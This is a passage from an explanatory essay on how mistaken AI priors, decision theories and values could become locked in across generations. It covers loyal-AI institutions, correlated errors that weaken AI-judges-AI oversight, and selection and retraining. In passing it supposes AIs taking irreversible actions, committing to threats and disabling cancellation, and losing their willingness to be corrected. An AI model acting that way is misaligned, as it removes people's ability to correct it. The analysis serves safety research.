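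The institution first has to preserve its goal. A written record preserves too little, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. A stored AI could answer such questions, and digital copies can last almost indefinitely. If each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% of the time with five. Storing the copies in different places keeps a local disaster from destroying them all.

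The institution also needs AIs that keep carrying out the goal. They have to learn about the world, which might change their goals. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI whenever a hard question arose, tell it the relevant facts and follow its verdict. It could brief several copies in different ways and let them compare their conclusions. AIs that had learned little could supervise those that had learned more. If some argument reliably changed the AIs' minds, the institution could keep them away from it, or even halt progress in philosophy.

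Finally, the institution must avoid disruption. Invasions, coups, new technologies and the deaths of leaders have brought down past regimes. An institution that dominated the world and used loyal AIs for every essential job would be much safer from these. It could afford to have an AI watch every person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues think the main remaining threat would be an alien civilisation.

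They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, so they are somewhat less certain that the AIs would stay faithful.

A feature of the world is often called locked in when nothing remains that could change it. Finnveden and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a feature is locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. This covers a society that could change its values but almost certainly won't.

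### From values to priors and decision theories

The argument about storage also applies to philosophical commitments. A perfect copy of an AI has the same prior and decision theory as the original, even if nobody knows what they are.

Many people would like their religion or constitution to last forever, but few would say the same of causal decision theory, so it is less obvious that anyone would work to preserve an inherited decision theory or prior. An institution could still preserve one by accident while protecting something else. Suppose its constitution requires it to keep people safe from floods, and it asks a fresh copy of the original AI whether to resume inspections of an old dam. The copy wants to keep people safe, but its prior puts the chance of a crack at one in a billion, so it advises against the expense. If the institution held a vote among several copies to remove drift,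 and one of them somehow realised that the prior was too low, the others would outvote it and the correction would be lost.

Some people might fix their beliefs on purpose. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill says he expects that people will eventually be able to modify their own beliefs precisely. A religious zealot might then choose to be so certain of a doctrine that no evidence could change their mind. In Bayesian terms, the zealot would assign every alternative a probability of zero.

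A mistaken self-trust rule could help other inherited mistakes last. When an AI changes its mind, the institution has to decide whether it has drifted or learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest showing a less-informed copy a summary of the AI's reasoning and asking whether that reasoning breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken. If the copy trusts only reasoning like its own, it will probably treat a new decision theory as drift.

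Halting philosophy would protect a decision theory particularly well, since people usually change their minds about decision theories in response to arguments rather than observations. Finnveden and colleagues concede that institutions which keep doing philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, in which case most value systems could not be stable for them. If Wei Dai is right that many starting points lead to the correct way of doing philosophy, most mistaken decision theories could not be stable for such institutions either.

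The argument about disruption is weaker for philosophical faults, because some of them make an AI easy to exploit. An institution run by a CDT agent would store copies of the original AI all over the world. Anyone who stole one could use it to predict and blackmail the agent, as the researcher does in Retro Blackmail. But if the institution had no rivals left, there might be nobody to exploit the fault and so reveal it.

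### How long a fault might last

The table shows what share of faults would remain after 50 generations if each fault persisted until some generation corrected it and then never returned. The rates are invented because nobody has measured a real one.

| Chance that a generation corrects the fault | Share of faults left after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| 5% every time | 8% |
| 0.1% every time | 95% |
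| 10% every time for half the faults, zero for the other half | 50% |
| 5% at first, then half as much in each new generation | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, then 0.1 percentage points more in each new generation | 27% |

The first figure is 0.95^50 and the second is 0.999^50. At 5%, half the faults disappear within about 14 generations, while at 0.1% this takes almost 700.

Both calculations assume that each generation has an independent chance of noticing the fault. This is their weakest assumption, because if each generation judges by the standard it inherited, the fiftieth will probably accept the fault for the same reason the first did.

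In the row with two kinds of fault, half of the faults look wrong by the inherited standard and half do not. The first generation corrects 5% of all the faults, as in the top row, so the early results would look equally encouraging. But no generation will ever correct the faults that don't look wrong, so they make up a growing share of those that remain.

Earlier changes might also make corrections rarer. Pu and colleagues warn that a system which revises its own improvement procedure may relax its criteria for accepting changes, so people would have to recheck any earlier guarantee. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a political version of this, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years might use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, and then for forty. In the table, if every generation halves the next one's chance of correcting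 a fault, about 90% of faults remain, however long the line continues.

Stuart Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* why repeated self-revision may stop in the wrong place. He imagines someone who keeps revising her moral views until they are consistent and she no longer wants to change them. She judges whether her final morality is good enough by its own standards, not by the views she started with, so the fact that she stops shows that her morality is stable but not that it is good.

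Errors along the way make this more likely, because a single error can end the process early. Suppose she is trying to reconcile respect for human cultures with individual freedom. If she drops one value completely, the conflict disappears and that value is unlikely to come back. Armstrong sees the same pattern in AIs whose successors differ from them in dangerous ways. The flood warner's designer similarly dropped unlikely hypotheses, and a successor that has never considered a cracked dam has no reason to restore that hypothesis.

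One of Armstrong's remedies is to stay close to the starting point. In the discussion of his post, a reader suggested that an AI shouldn't be allowed to resolve conflicts in its morality by simplifying that morality. Armstrong recalled proposing something similar, that an AI's values should stay about as complex as human ones. A similar check on priors would have flagged the flood warner for considering far fewer hypotheses than its designer.

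*SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for keeping self-improving models aligned, measures each model's drift from the initial model instead of the previous one. This also has a drawback, because if the initial model has a bad prior, correcting it will look like drift.

### Competition and drift

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson gives several reasons to doubt that values will freeze. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values often change. Software can be copied perfectly, but it too changes and "consistently rots". Hanson can easily imagine many immortal AIs competing without any taking over.

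The same could be true of priors and decision theories. Even an AI that approves of its own design may let parts of it drift when two options look equally good. But drift would remove a fault only by luck, and could just as easily remove something worth keeping. Forethought's essay also disputes the idea that past change means change will continue. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot.

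Competition is a better reason to expect correction. Several companies build leading models, so a fault in one company's models may be missing from the others. Customers can compare the models, and rivals have an incentive to publicise a mistake that a company's own reviewers may miss because they share it with their model.

How much this helps depends on how different the models really are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as this many independent judges:

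n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so they counted as only about 1.4 independent judges.

This problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

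Variety helped in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Six leading models counted as about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8. A company looking for blind spots in its model might therefore learn more from an older or unusual model than from its closest rival. But all of these studies used questions with accepted answers, and nobody knows whether models' philosophical mistakes are equally similar.

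### Retraining on human data

New language models also learn from human writing, and most of the people who wrote it never shared the designer's prior. Learning from this writing could correct a fault that no AI in the line would notice. Research on "iterated learning" shows why such outside data matters.

In iterated learning, each learner teaches the next. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the main result, that a chain of Bayesian learners with the same prior comes to reflect that prior, whatever the first teacher believed.

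Suppose each AI in a line either heeds unlikely disasters or ignores them, and each starts with a 75% prior probability on ignoring them. Each AI sees one example from its predecessor, which shows the predecessor's true habit 80% of the time. The AI then updates by Bayes' rule and picks its own habit at random, using the updated probabilities. If the first AI heeds unlikely disasters, its successor has a 53% chance of ignoring them. That chance rises to 73% after three generations and approaches 75% in the long run.

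Repairing only one AI would therefore achieve little. An engineer would need to change the prior that all the AIs share, or give every generation enough outside examples to outweigh it. A habit that one designer taught would likewise fade if the shared prior didn't favour it.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesians, and the difference may not be reassuring. Models trained on other models' output tend to lose information about improbable events, which the flood warner needed. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), repeated self-training should strengthen a model's existing biases, such as a preference for simplicity, if it learns from examples in a roughly Bayesian way.

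Human data is a weaker remedy if people get their opinions from AI. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that people hired to label training data sometimes hand the work to an AI model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the resulting feedback loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate a number, and each person keeps making independent, noisy measurements of it. The AI learns from the people's beliefs, and they learn from the AI. The people don't realise that the AI's opinion already contains their own, so they count the same evidence twice.

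Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, the group is certain to miss the truth, and in their simulations it became confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the value exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1.

This probably happens less easily than the model suggests. People tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, and fact-checking can break the loop. Qiu and colleagues also looked at real conversations with chatbots and found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions came out, although variety increased in some cases. This is some evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that anyone has become stuck with a false belief.

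### Selection against costly faults

Faults that cost money should become rarer, because people will stop using the AIs that have them. Finnveden and colleagues expect this selection to be weak for values, since capable AIs with different final goals could be equally good at gaining resources. It should be stronger for decision theories and priors, because an AI that keeps losing money to accurate predictors is worse at achieving almost any goal. Both its owners and its rivals therefore have a reason to notice the fault.

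Selection is bad at removing faults that do harm only in rare disasters. The flood warner's cut-off speeds up its work every day and does no harm until the dam cracks. Until then, competition favours the cut-off, and rival companies may adopt it too. Selection would also do little against a fault whose victims can't complain or take their business elsewhere. If an AI gives too low a probability to insects being able to suffer, for example, the insects can't put any commercial pressure on its owner.

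Later generations might still become better at finding such faults, either because they reason better or because people learn what to look for. In the last row of the table, the chance of correction rises from 0.1% to 5% by the fiftieth generation. About a quarter of the faults would remain by then, and that share would keep falling quickly. The case in which the chance keeps halving leads to the opposite conclusion, and too few generations have passed to show which case is closer to the truth.

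### Stability worth having

A world where nothing lasted would also be dangerous. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people may want to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. They think the best institutions might resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

An AI's willingness to let people correct it is a good candidate for this kind of stability. If drift or competition removed that willingness, people would lose their best way of fixing everything else. They would therefore want an AI that readily changes its prior for good reasons but stays willing to be corrected.

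MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox," in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson considers this dangerous because a central power strong enough to limit competition could freeze values itself. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition alone. A regulator could cause a similar problem by requiring every developer to use one approved prior. This would prevent some bad priors but also remove the rival models that might have exposed a mistake in the approved one.

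A mistake could become permanent in only part of the world. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a possible future in which groups with different moral views divide up the available resources. One group might keep a mistaken view forever, even as other groups abandoned it. Its leaders might even foresee that a certain argument would change their minds, and so make sure they never heard it.

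### Acts that nobody can undo

Competition, retraining and selection all take time, and an AI could do something irreversible before they correct an inherited mistake. One of MacAskill's examples is settling space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The AIs that planned the expedition would rely on some prior and some decision theory, and later AIs with better ones might be unable to take the star systems back.

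Smaller acts can be just as irreversible. An AI that discounts unlikely disasters might approve a pesticide that wipes out a species. Another might commit to carrying out a threat and disable any way to cancel it.

Even a fault that someone would eventually correct can do permanent harm if an AI does something irreversible because of it first. Suppose that in each generation there is a 5% chance that someone corrects the fault and a 1% chance that an AI takes such an irreversible action, and that the two never both happen in the same generation. The chance that the irreversible action comes first is then about 17%. If the chance of correction is only 0.1% per generation, it is about 91%.

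On these figures, preventing irreversible acts may be more useful than finding faults faster. Doubling the chance of correction from 5% to 10% would reduce the risk from 17% to about 9%. If people reserved most irreversible decisions for themselves, and so cut the chance of such an act from 1% to 0.1% per generation, the risk would fall to about 2%, even with the chance of correction still at 5%.
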